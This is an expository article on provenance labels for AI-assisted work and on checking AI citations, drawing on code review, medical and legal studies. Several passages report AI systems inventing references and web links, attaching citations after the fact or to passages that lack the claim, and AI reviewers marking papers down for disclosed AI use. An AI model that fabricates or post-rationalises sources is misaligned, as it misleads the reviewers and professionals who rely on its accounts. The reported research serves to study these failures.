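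The tag originally named the tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, argued that naming models gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. In an earlier draft, Brauner noted that a short tag would still signal to reviewers that the code might need careful review. The July patch carries the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, which suggests that the shorter tag is already in the kernel or on its way there.

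Brauner is probably right that a maintainer reviewing a patch doesn't need to know which version of a language model helped, because they will look for the same mistakes either way. But if one model later turns out to introduce a particular security flaw, the full tag would let developers search for that model's commits. With the short tag, they would have to check every AI-assisted commit in the project. HL7's guide has a place for the model's identity for this reason, though it also makes that part optional.

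Both forms of the tag cover a whole commit. Git can show which commit last changed each line, so a reader can trace a suspicious line back to an Assisted-by tag. The tag does not prove that AI wrote the line, because the human may have written it and used AI elsewhere in the commit. The trace can fail if someone later reformats the file, since Git may attribute the lines to the reformatting commit.

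A format that attributes individual lines has to record the file, its version and the line range. If it also stores a fingerprint of the text, software can find the lines again after they move. But an ordinary fingerprint stops matching once somebody changes a character, and the software cannot determine from it whether the line is still the AI's. Putting AI-written changes in separate commits from human ones is simpler and gives some of the same benefit, because the ordinary commit tag then covers only the AI's changes.

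Other formats are less detailed. The eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* introduces the AI Declaration Format, a single file in a project that describes how its makers used AI and can list the modules AI helped with. Adding the file takes about five minutes, according to the article, and an accompanying tool flags contradictions, such as three models listed in a declaration that no AI was used. The file is useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the project, but less useful to someone checking a particular line of code.

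### Labels that cover everything

The credits of HL7's own guide list nine people "and various LLM tools used and controlled by the above contributors". This is honest and may be enough for a credits page, but it is too vague for a provenance label because it would apply equally whether AI only corrected the commas or wrote every requirement.

A label is probably too broad if many of an organisation's documents carry it, or if reviewers can't name anything they would do differently without it. The organisation can fix this by labelling smaller pieces of the document and stating what the tool did, for example "AI completed this citation from a partial entry". If AI did draft everything, the organisation should keep one notice for the whole document and use the space beside each claim for its source or review status.

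### Labels that disappear

Some labels are designed to disappear. He and Do describe two data tools that colour the cells AI has filled in and remove the colour once a user reviews or revises them. One tool uses coloured dots that only the data's authors can see, and only while the data is a draft, because the team did not want to overload the published table. Hiding the dots is reasonable for ordinary readers but a problem for a second reviewer, such as a partner who checks an associate's work and can't see which cells AI filled in. The software can keep the underlying information when it hides the colour, so that a second reviewer can turn the colour back on.

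Copying causes more accidental losses. The AIAST code is fairly portable because it is part of the record, not just its appearance. *IHE Updates for PCC and ITI* (2024), a page on a health-data security blog, explains that other formats can carry it too, including older HL7 formats and DICOM, the standard for medical images. But a doctor who copies "HbA1c 9.4%" from the screen into a referral letter will normally copy only the text. Likewise, a developer who pastes code into another project leaves its commit message behind.

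AI-generated text can lose its label when someone copies it from one program to another. Signs of this include an unlabelled passage that matches a stored AI output, and a large block of text that enters a document in a single step with no history. If one organisation controls both programs, it can make them transfer the label with the text. Otherwise, the receiving program should mark pasted text as being of unknown origin instead of assuming a person wrote it.

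Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the content, can help a little. Google's SynthID survives mild paraphrasing of text but becomes harder to detect after heavy rewriting or translation, according to He and Do. A surviving watermark shows only that AI was involved at some point, not what a person changed afterwards.

### "Reviewed by a human"

HL7's lab example also has this problem. An HL7 summary page describes the lab result's Provenance as documenting work by an AI, "verified by a human", but the record in the table above lists only the AI. Either the summary is wrong or someone left the verifier out of the record. A reader who saw only the summary would trust the result more than the record justifies.

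Naming a verifier is better, but a label also needs to state what the verifier checked. HL7's change history for its list of codes for types of AI system names GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, as the author of the first version in September 2025 and John Moehrke, an editor of the guide, as the verifier. The entry doesn't show whether he checked the definitions, compared the list with existing codes or just confirmed that the file would load. Similarly, the declaration file in the eScience Center article records a review of type "human_in_the_loop" but not what the human looked at.

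A review field that holds only a name or the word "true" is the obvious sign of a cursory review. Approval times can be another, since forty approvals in one minute probably mean that somebody approved the whole batch at once.

The record should list what the reviewer checked, what they compared it with, what they changed and when they finished. It should also allow "not checked" as an answer, because otherwise reviewers can only record approval, even for items they didn't check. HL7's format can hold some of this. A Provenance resource can refer to individual fields, so a hospital could create a separate one for the check and attach it only to the value and the date. Publishers that rely on the human-review exception to the EU's labelling duty could also use this record.

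A name is still useful. One of He and Do's interviewees had found in a user study that people wanted to see who had last reviewed an entry so that they could ask that person for context.

### Mixed authorship

Sometimes the question of who wrote a sentence has no true answer. One person He and Do interviewed imagined working out all the connections in an argument themselves and then having AI write all of the text. Another described asking AI for a chart, then for labels that appear under the cursor, then for a zoom function, and wondered whether the result was "100% AI-generated". A third, who works on a tool for writing courses, saw no good way to track contributions when users can edit anything.

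A precise percentage with no method behind it is a warning sign. The AI Declaration Format is more careful, since the article's own declaration describes the work as "mostly human" and marks this as self-reported. But it also lists both drafting and editing among the AI's activities, and a reader cannot tell which paragraphs the AI drafted. Another warning sign is that two people who worked on the document would label the same paragraph differently.

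Storing both the AI's output and the text the professional signed is more practical than trying to divide the credit between the AI and the professional. A reviewer can compare the two versions to see exactly what changed, then treat the passage as mixed and check each claim, whoever wrote it. However, organisations may not want to keep the AI's output. In one of HL7's scenarios, an AI analyses a patient's results before an appointment, and the clinician uses the analysis while writing a report with the AI's help. The final record names both of them, but the clinic does not keep the analysis, so nobody can later tell which recommendations began with the AI.

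Chains of AI systems raise a similar difficulty, and this version of HL7's guide deliberately leaves them out. For example, one model might transcribe a phone call and another might fill in a form from the transcript. Sussdorff's team saves the transcript as a separate resource with a dictation label and its own Provenance. If the form shows the wrong dose, a reviewer can check whether the transcript has the same error.

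## How labels change the way reviewers read

A reviewer can read an accurate label and still miss the mistake beside it. Suppose the official who checked Deloitte's footnotes had seen "AI completed this citation" next to footnote 48. The official might have thought less of Deloitte, doubted that the book was real, or searched for it and found that it wasn't. Only the search would have corrected the report. Researchers measure these effects separately, as trust in the author, belief in the content and errors found. Most experiments on AI labels measure trust or belief, and very few measure how many errors working professionals find.

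### Trust in the author

Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke, business professors at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *The transparency dilemma*, their paper on the experiments, covers tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art. People consistently trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI, according to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

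Their later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust to doubts about whether AI use is typical of such work and whether the person who used it is committed and authentic. A reader can have all these doubts without finding anything wrong with the work.

A test closer to software engineers' daily work gave a different result. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code. Each piece carried randomly assigned labels showing the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the author's competence or the code. However, they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior colleague.

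Nearly all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated AI-assisted engineers 9% less competent, and the penalty came from the reviewers who had not adopted AI. The penalty for disclosing AI use may therefore fade in workplaces where everyone uses it.

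Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft study contained a total of eight seeded bugs, which are known mistakes that researchers place in test material to see how many of them reviewers catch. The study measured ratings and the number of comments, but not how many bugs reviewers found. The AI label did not change the number of comments.

### Belief in the content

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly lowered readers' interest in the policy but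 had no significant effect on their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

The label had less effect on perceived accuracy among participants who first read a short introduction to generative AI, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the original drop. The survey took place in mid-2024, and the effect could be smaller today. Nobody asked the participants to check the article, so the study can't show whether the label made them more careful or only more doubtful.

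AI reviewers can also become more doubtful without checking anything. Academic conferences have begun to use AI models to help review papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, replacing only each paper's statement about AI use. Across 23,652 reviews, no model gave significantly different ratings when the statement said AI had helped with writing, code or research. When it said AI had done all the work, all six models gave lower ratings on average.

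That drop ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 when it first wrote about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Writing a review first made much less difference to the other models tested both ways. Three of the six models also gave papers lower ratings when an AI agent had run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step. In a simulated conference that accepted the best 27.4% of papers, those three models rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than a second review alone would have.

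It may be reasonable to doubt experiments that an AI ran by itself, but Leysen and colleagues respond that such doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data. Their AI reviewers did not examine them. Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper.

### Belief in what has no label

Labelling one item can change what people think of the items around it. Researchers who study misinformation warnings call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) explains that readers find unmarked items more credible when others carry a warning, even after researchers explain the labelling policy to them.

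AI labels can have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims the images illustrated. But participants treated a label about a picture's origin as if it were about the truth of the claim, so they also became more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones.

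This is a particular concern for partly AI-written documents. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Mitrevska and colleagues also summarise, people saw identical Airbnb profiles described as written by a person or by AI. The AI description lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of both. A legal memo with forty citations, ten of them marked as AI-generated, is also a mixture. Its reviewer may check those ten and skim the other thirty, even though people also make citation errors, such as giving the wrong page number. These studies all concern belief, and none tested professionals looking for errors.

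### Errors found by professionals

The best-known experiment on errors, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), predates most professional use of language models. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

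| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reader knew that the suggestions came from an AI, yet accuracy still fell steeply. However, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated. It was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the system credible. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. It also can't isolate the effect of the label, because the radiologists never saw the same suggestions attributed to a colleague.

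In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases.

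The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as readily. Wrong advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy among both the radiologists and the other doctors, and its supposed source made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors never gave the right diagnosis when the advice was wrong. The study is the closest test of whether an AI label helps professionals catch mistakes, but each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, so it could have missed a small benefit.

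A 2025 trial in Pakistan shows that the problem extends to language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

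The physicians who received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and were 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. These averages include the three cases in which their recommendations were sound, so the drop on the flawed cases was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it can't show whether the course helped. Both groups knew that the recommendations came from ChatGPT, so the effect of the label was again untested.

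Automation bias also includes missing problems that the machine fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that professionals can take the absence of a mark as reassurance, much as ordinary readers do with unlabelled claims.

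### Do labels prompt scrutiny?

The usual argument for labels is that a reviewer will notice the label, expect mistakes, check the passage more closely and so find more errors. If any of these steps fails, the label won't improve the review.

Readers often fail to notice a label. In an online experiment, *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of participants who were shown an AI source label later answered that the text had no source. In the Microsoft study, some engineers clearly noticed the AI label, but only 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on work with the label mentioned AI, against 7 of 236 on work without it. A mark beside a single citation might be harder to miss than a line about the whole text, though these experiments did not test that.

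Whether an AI label makes people expect mistakes depends on what they already think of AI. The British public and Gaube's radiologists expected more mistakes when they saw the label, but the other doctors in Gaube's study and the Microsoft engineers did not. In another X-ray study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians rated it more highly when it carried an AI label. A reviewer with a high opinion of AI may find the label reassuring.

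The best evidence that labels lead to closer checking comes from translation. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) asked 60 master's students to rate and correct two translations, one by a person and one by an AI. Half the students saw the true labels and half saw them swapped. Students made more edits to a translation when they believed it came from an AI, and were more sensitive to errors. They also rated it lower even when the quality was equivalent, so some of the extra edits may have been unnecessary and taken time that could have gone to fixing real errors.

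Other studies found no such increase in effort. Gaube's radiologists thought less of the AI's advice but were no better at resisting it, and the Microsoft engineers did not write more comments. When Mitrevska and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people looking at portraits, a label led to more but shorter glances and did not increase total viewing time. Portraits are very different from legal memos, but reviewers may likewise notice a label without spending longer on the work.

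There is only weak evidence that a plain "AI-generated" label helps reviewers catch errors. The label can lower their opinion of the work without making them better at finding its faults.

There is better evidence for labels that show reviewers where to look. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each case. The lights were based on the average rating from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

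Both groups knew the advice came from an AI, so the gain came from the extra information about how far to trust it. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The light can also be wrong. If all three models make the same mistake, a green light beside it could make the reviewer less likely to catch it.

### The incentive to under-report

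Labels often depend on authors being honest about their use of AI, and reviewers may judge them more harshly for it. Leysen and colleagues argue that when a reviewer penalises disclosure, authors have a clear incentive to understate what the AI did. They cite a study by He and Bu, who found that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

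Many authors may have thought their use of AI too minor to mention, so the gap does not prove that they feared a penalty. A creator of financial content whom LeeYouk interviewed had both motives. The creator had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and had not disclosed it, partly because the edits seemed minor and partly from worry that viewers would see an AI label and scroll past.

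Not disclosing AI use also carries a risk. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Disclosure is therefore the better choice for an author who is likely to be found out, but an author who expects never to be caught may still prefer to say nothing.

One remedy is to make disclosure compulsory, so that a label no longer singles out honest authors. ICLR did this for its 2027 conference, and none of the 160 statements that Leysen and colleagues read claimed that the authors had used no AI. But some were vague, such as "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or doing much of the research. Compulsory labels also don't remove the penalty, and because the AI reviewers marked some papers down more than others, it can still change how papers rank.

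Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could collect the statement without showing it to the AI reviewer. They also think AI use should not matter when someone checks claims or references. This makes sense if the reviewer can check everything, but a reviewer who can't can still use the label to decide where to look. An organisation could show the label to the person checking the work and hide it from anyone judging the author's performance.

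It would also help if the drafting software wrote the label, as some of the tools described earlier do, because the author would then have less opportunity to leave it out.

More detailed labels may have drawbacks. LeeYouk cites a study in which detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often, but also lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe. A label for a professional reviewer can at least focus on the task. For example, "AI supplied this title; look it up in the catalogue" gives the reviewer a specific check to do without commenting on the author's effort. The traffic-light trial supports directing attention this way, though it did not measure what the physicians thought of anyone who had used AI.

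## Linking claims to sources, and checking the links

A label can direct a reviewer to a claim, but the reviewer then needs something to check it against, which in most AI tools is a citation. How useful the citation is depends partly on when the software added it.

### How a citation gets into an answer

Many tools retrieve passages, number them, and have the model insert the numbers as it writes its answer. The model generates these citations the same way it generates the rest of the text. Other tools wait until the answer is finished, then run a separate program to find a passage that matches each sentence. The program may compare the wording, or use a second model to judge whether the sentence follows from the passage. A citation matched afterwards shows that a similar passage exists, but not where the sentence came from. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) add in *VeriCite* that this matching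 works poorly when one sentence needs several sources.

Their own system assigns citations before it writes the final answer. The model goes through the retrieved passages one at a time and writes down what each contributes to the answer. A checking model removes any statement that its passage does not support, and the software tags the rest with the passage's number. The model then writes the final answer from the tagged statements and keeps the tags. On five open models, this gave better citations than simpler methods without making the answers less accurate.

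All these methods depend on the software having retrieved documents. A model with no documents can still write a reference, which may look like Deloitte's footnote 48.

Tools that write long research reports have more places to lose a citation, because typically one AI agent searches the web, another turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received, in three open-source systems. An agent made an error if a sentence it wrote had no basis in its input, relied on input that had no citation, lost its citation, or kept only some of the citations it needed. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few errors. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations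 and the rest were citation faults, so a reviewer who finds an unsupported sentence may still find its source in the notes, if the tool keeps them.

### How precisely the citation points

A tool can offer the reviewer:

- a document, such as a link to a 150-page guideline;
- a page or section within it;
- the exact passage, quoted beside the claim;
- the passage with the relevant words marked.

Each step down the list saves some searching. With a link to the whole guideline, the reviewer has to find the right sentence before judging it, and a busy reviewer may only check that the guideline covers the right disease. Marked words are the quickest to check, but they draw attention to what matches, so a better display also marks the words in the claim that have no match in the passage.

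Some evidence suggests that a passage is enough for simple checks. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some an explanation written by a language model. Those with the paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people who saw them missed more errors. Irons and colleagues think the full article may still be safer for complicated answers.

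### Citation support and citation faithfulness

A cited passage can back a claim without having influenced it. Such a citation has support but lacks citation faithfulness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical tool that answers a question about drug interactions from its training and then attaches a document that happens to agree. The table extends this example to a tool that warns against taking two drugs together and cites a leaflet.

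| | The leaflet influenced the warning | The leaflet did not influence the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The leaflet backs the warning** | The leaflet warns against the combination, and the tool takes the warning from it. | The tool produces the warning from its training, then attaches a leaflet that confirms it. |
| **The leaflet does not back the warning** | The leaflet warns only patients with kidney disease, and the tool extends the warning to everyone. | The tool produces the warning from its training, then attaches a leaflet that names both drugs but has no warning. |

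A reviewer needs support to accept the claim. If an up-to-date leaflet plainly warns against the combination, it doesn't matter how the tool arrived at its sentence. Faithfulness matters more to whoever runs the tool. If the manufacturer withdraws the warning and the hospital loads the new leaflet, a tool that works from the leaflet will change its answer, but one that works from its training may repeat the old warning and cite the new leaflet for it.

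A reviewer can check support by reading, but not faithfulness, because a model can write the same text whether or not it used the source. To study faithfulness, Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it the same questions with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed whether it cited the document. Citing depended heavily on whether the same name, such as Uganda, appeared in both the question and the document. This process seemed partly separate from working out the answer. The study used simple questions about single facts, so the process may differ for a legal argument.

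### A test of citations attached after the fact

Khan and Bhuyan's September 2026 study, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can move to the wrong passage. They had another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer questions from five passages and end every sentence with one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in an answer, added them to a passage the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, they counted it as post-rationalized, meaning the model had attached it after the fact.

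In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

A citation might also move for some other reason, so the study included a control without the planted words. In the main version of the test, removing the words restores the original input exactly, so the control rate is zero by design. The control mattered in another version, which planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted citations.

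The next table shows how often the citation moved in the main version. Three of the four question sets use Wikipedia, and the fourth, RAGTruth, uses other web text. The last three models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with further training that rewarded correct final answers.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
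| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is about one in eleven. The extra training did not help. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, and the only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did three points worse on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement makes sense, because a model that gives the right answer with the wrong citation still earns the full reward. In normal use these models run their own searches, which the test did not allow, so it can't rule out a benefit there.

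One in seven is the share of citations that moved after someone tampered with the passages, not the share that were wrong to begin with. In the Joker example, the model's original citation was fine. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the altered passage did contain the planted words, so a model that cited it may just have been following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test does show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation, so a reviewer who sees the claim's wording in a passage should still read the rest of it.

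### Sources that do not exist

Invented references remain common. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 in a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models.

In medicine, the rate of fabricated references varies greatly between AI tools. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, but found that 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.13% of the 2,736 references ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic recommendations were fabricated. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail, so a wrong page number or title alone is weak evidence of fabrication.

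Web links are easier to test in bulk. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked more than 50,000 links from research tools. If a link didn't open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A link with no copy there had probably never existed, rather than stopped working, though the archive misses some real pages. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links did not open and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, but the remedy Rao and colleagues tested is still useful. When they let three models check and correct their own links, the share that didn't open fell below 1%, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

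Software can do most of the work of checking links before a reviewer sees the draft. But a link that opens may still lead to a page that does not support the claim.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. The models were told to put a word-for-word quotation after every claim. Software checked whether each quotation was genuine. A language model then judged whether the quotations backed every detail of the claim, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators. The last column of the table also includes claims whose missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

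| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported once the missing evidence is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude-opus-5's low figure of 37.1% does not mean that most of its claims were wrong. Usually the quotation supported only part of the claim, because the model had added a detail, such as a dose, that it hadn't quoted. Less often, the model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or applied it to too many patients. Outright contradictions were very rare. The questions were written to be answerable from the guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues expect worse results for questions that aren't.

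*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations*, another medical test, found that 23 of the 25 research articles Gemini cited on knee injuries supported its statements. For one of the other two, Gemini had presented the article's hypothesis as a finding, and a reviewer who saw only that sentence might have accepted it.

Lawyers have the same problem with AI tools built for legal work. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted using legal points from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

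Another model can catch some of these errors, but it is less reliable when a citation gives the right case and the wrong page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations, changed either the case or only the page number, and asked models whether the cited text supported the claim. The models caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs, because they tended to accept any page on the right topic. Stricter models also rejected more valid citations. GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages in court opinions but wrongly flagged 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. Verma created these errors artificially, and some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, but passing such a check is still weak evidence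 that a source supports a claim.

### What sources do to reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| The answer came with | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong |
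|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone were the better aid to judgement, as they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Even so, people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. (The questions were ones that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.)

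Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the stated answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Reviewers can quickly check for contradictions before opening any source.

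Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may simply open more links, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the benefit may come more from the reputation of the linked sites than from their content. But reputation can't easily explain why sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, since a reputable link should make a wrong answer more convincing too.

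These sources were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links could make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations to the steps of a data analysis tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested source and confidence indicators on 5,151 people and found only small effects on what they thought of an answer. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), concludes that sources help by making checking easier, while general warnings that AI can be wrong have weak and mixed effects. It also notes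 that nearly all the studies measure whether people relied on the AI, and few measure whether anyone checked.

### How often people open the sources

Outside the laboratory, people open even fewer sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The study counted only the first three links. Most searches also have low stakes, so a lawyer checking a brief should open sources more often.

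But people who were specifically asked to judge accuracy did not do much better. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, participants who were asked to think aloud opened sources 63.8% of the time, possibly because they were being watched.

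The number of links makes checking harder. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews on medical questions averaged 8.5 sources when they cited any, in a text of under 300 words. A reviewer with five such answers would have more than forty pages to open. People may also open the wrong links. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of one tool were slightly more likely to click on citations in reports that an AI had rated as high quality. A reviewer would do better to start with the reports rated lower.

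None of these studies followed professionals who had to sign the work. An organisation can find out how its own reviewers behave by logging which sources they open before approving a claim.

### Checking a claim, step by step

One of claude-opus-5's answers in the study by Zhang and colleagues concerned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The model wrote that the patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk. The quotation beneath began "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and went on to mention preeclampsia. A reviewer could check the claim in this order:

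1. The source exists. The reviewer finds the guideline on its publisher's website and confirms the title, year and section.
2. It is current. The four guidelines in the study date from 2019 to 2026, so a newer one may have replaced some of the advice in the oldest. The reviewer also looks for later updates.
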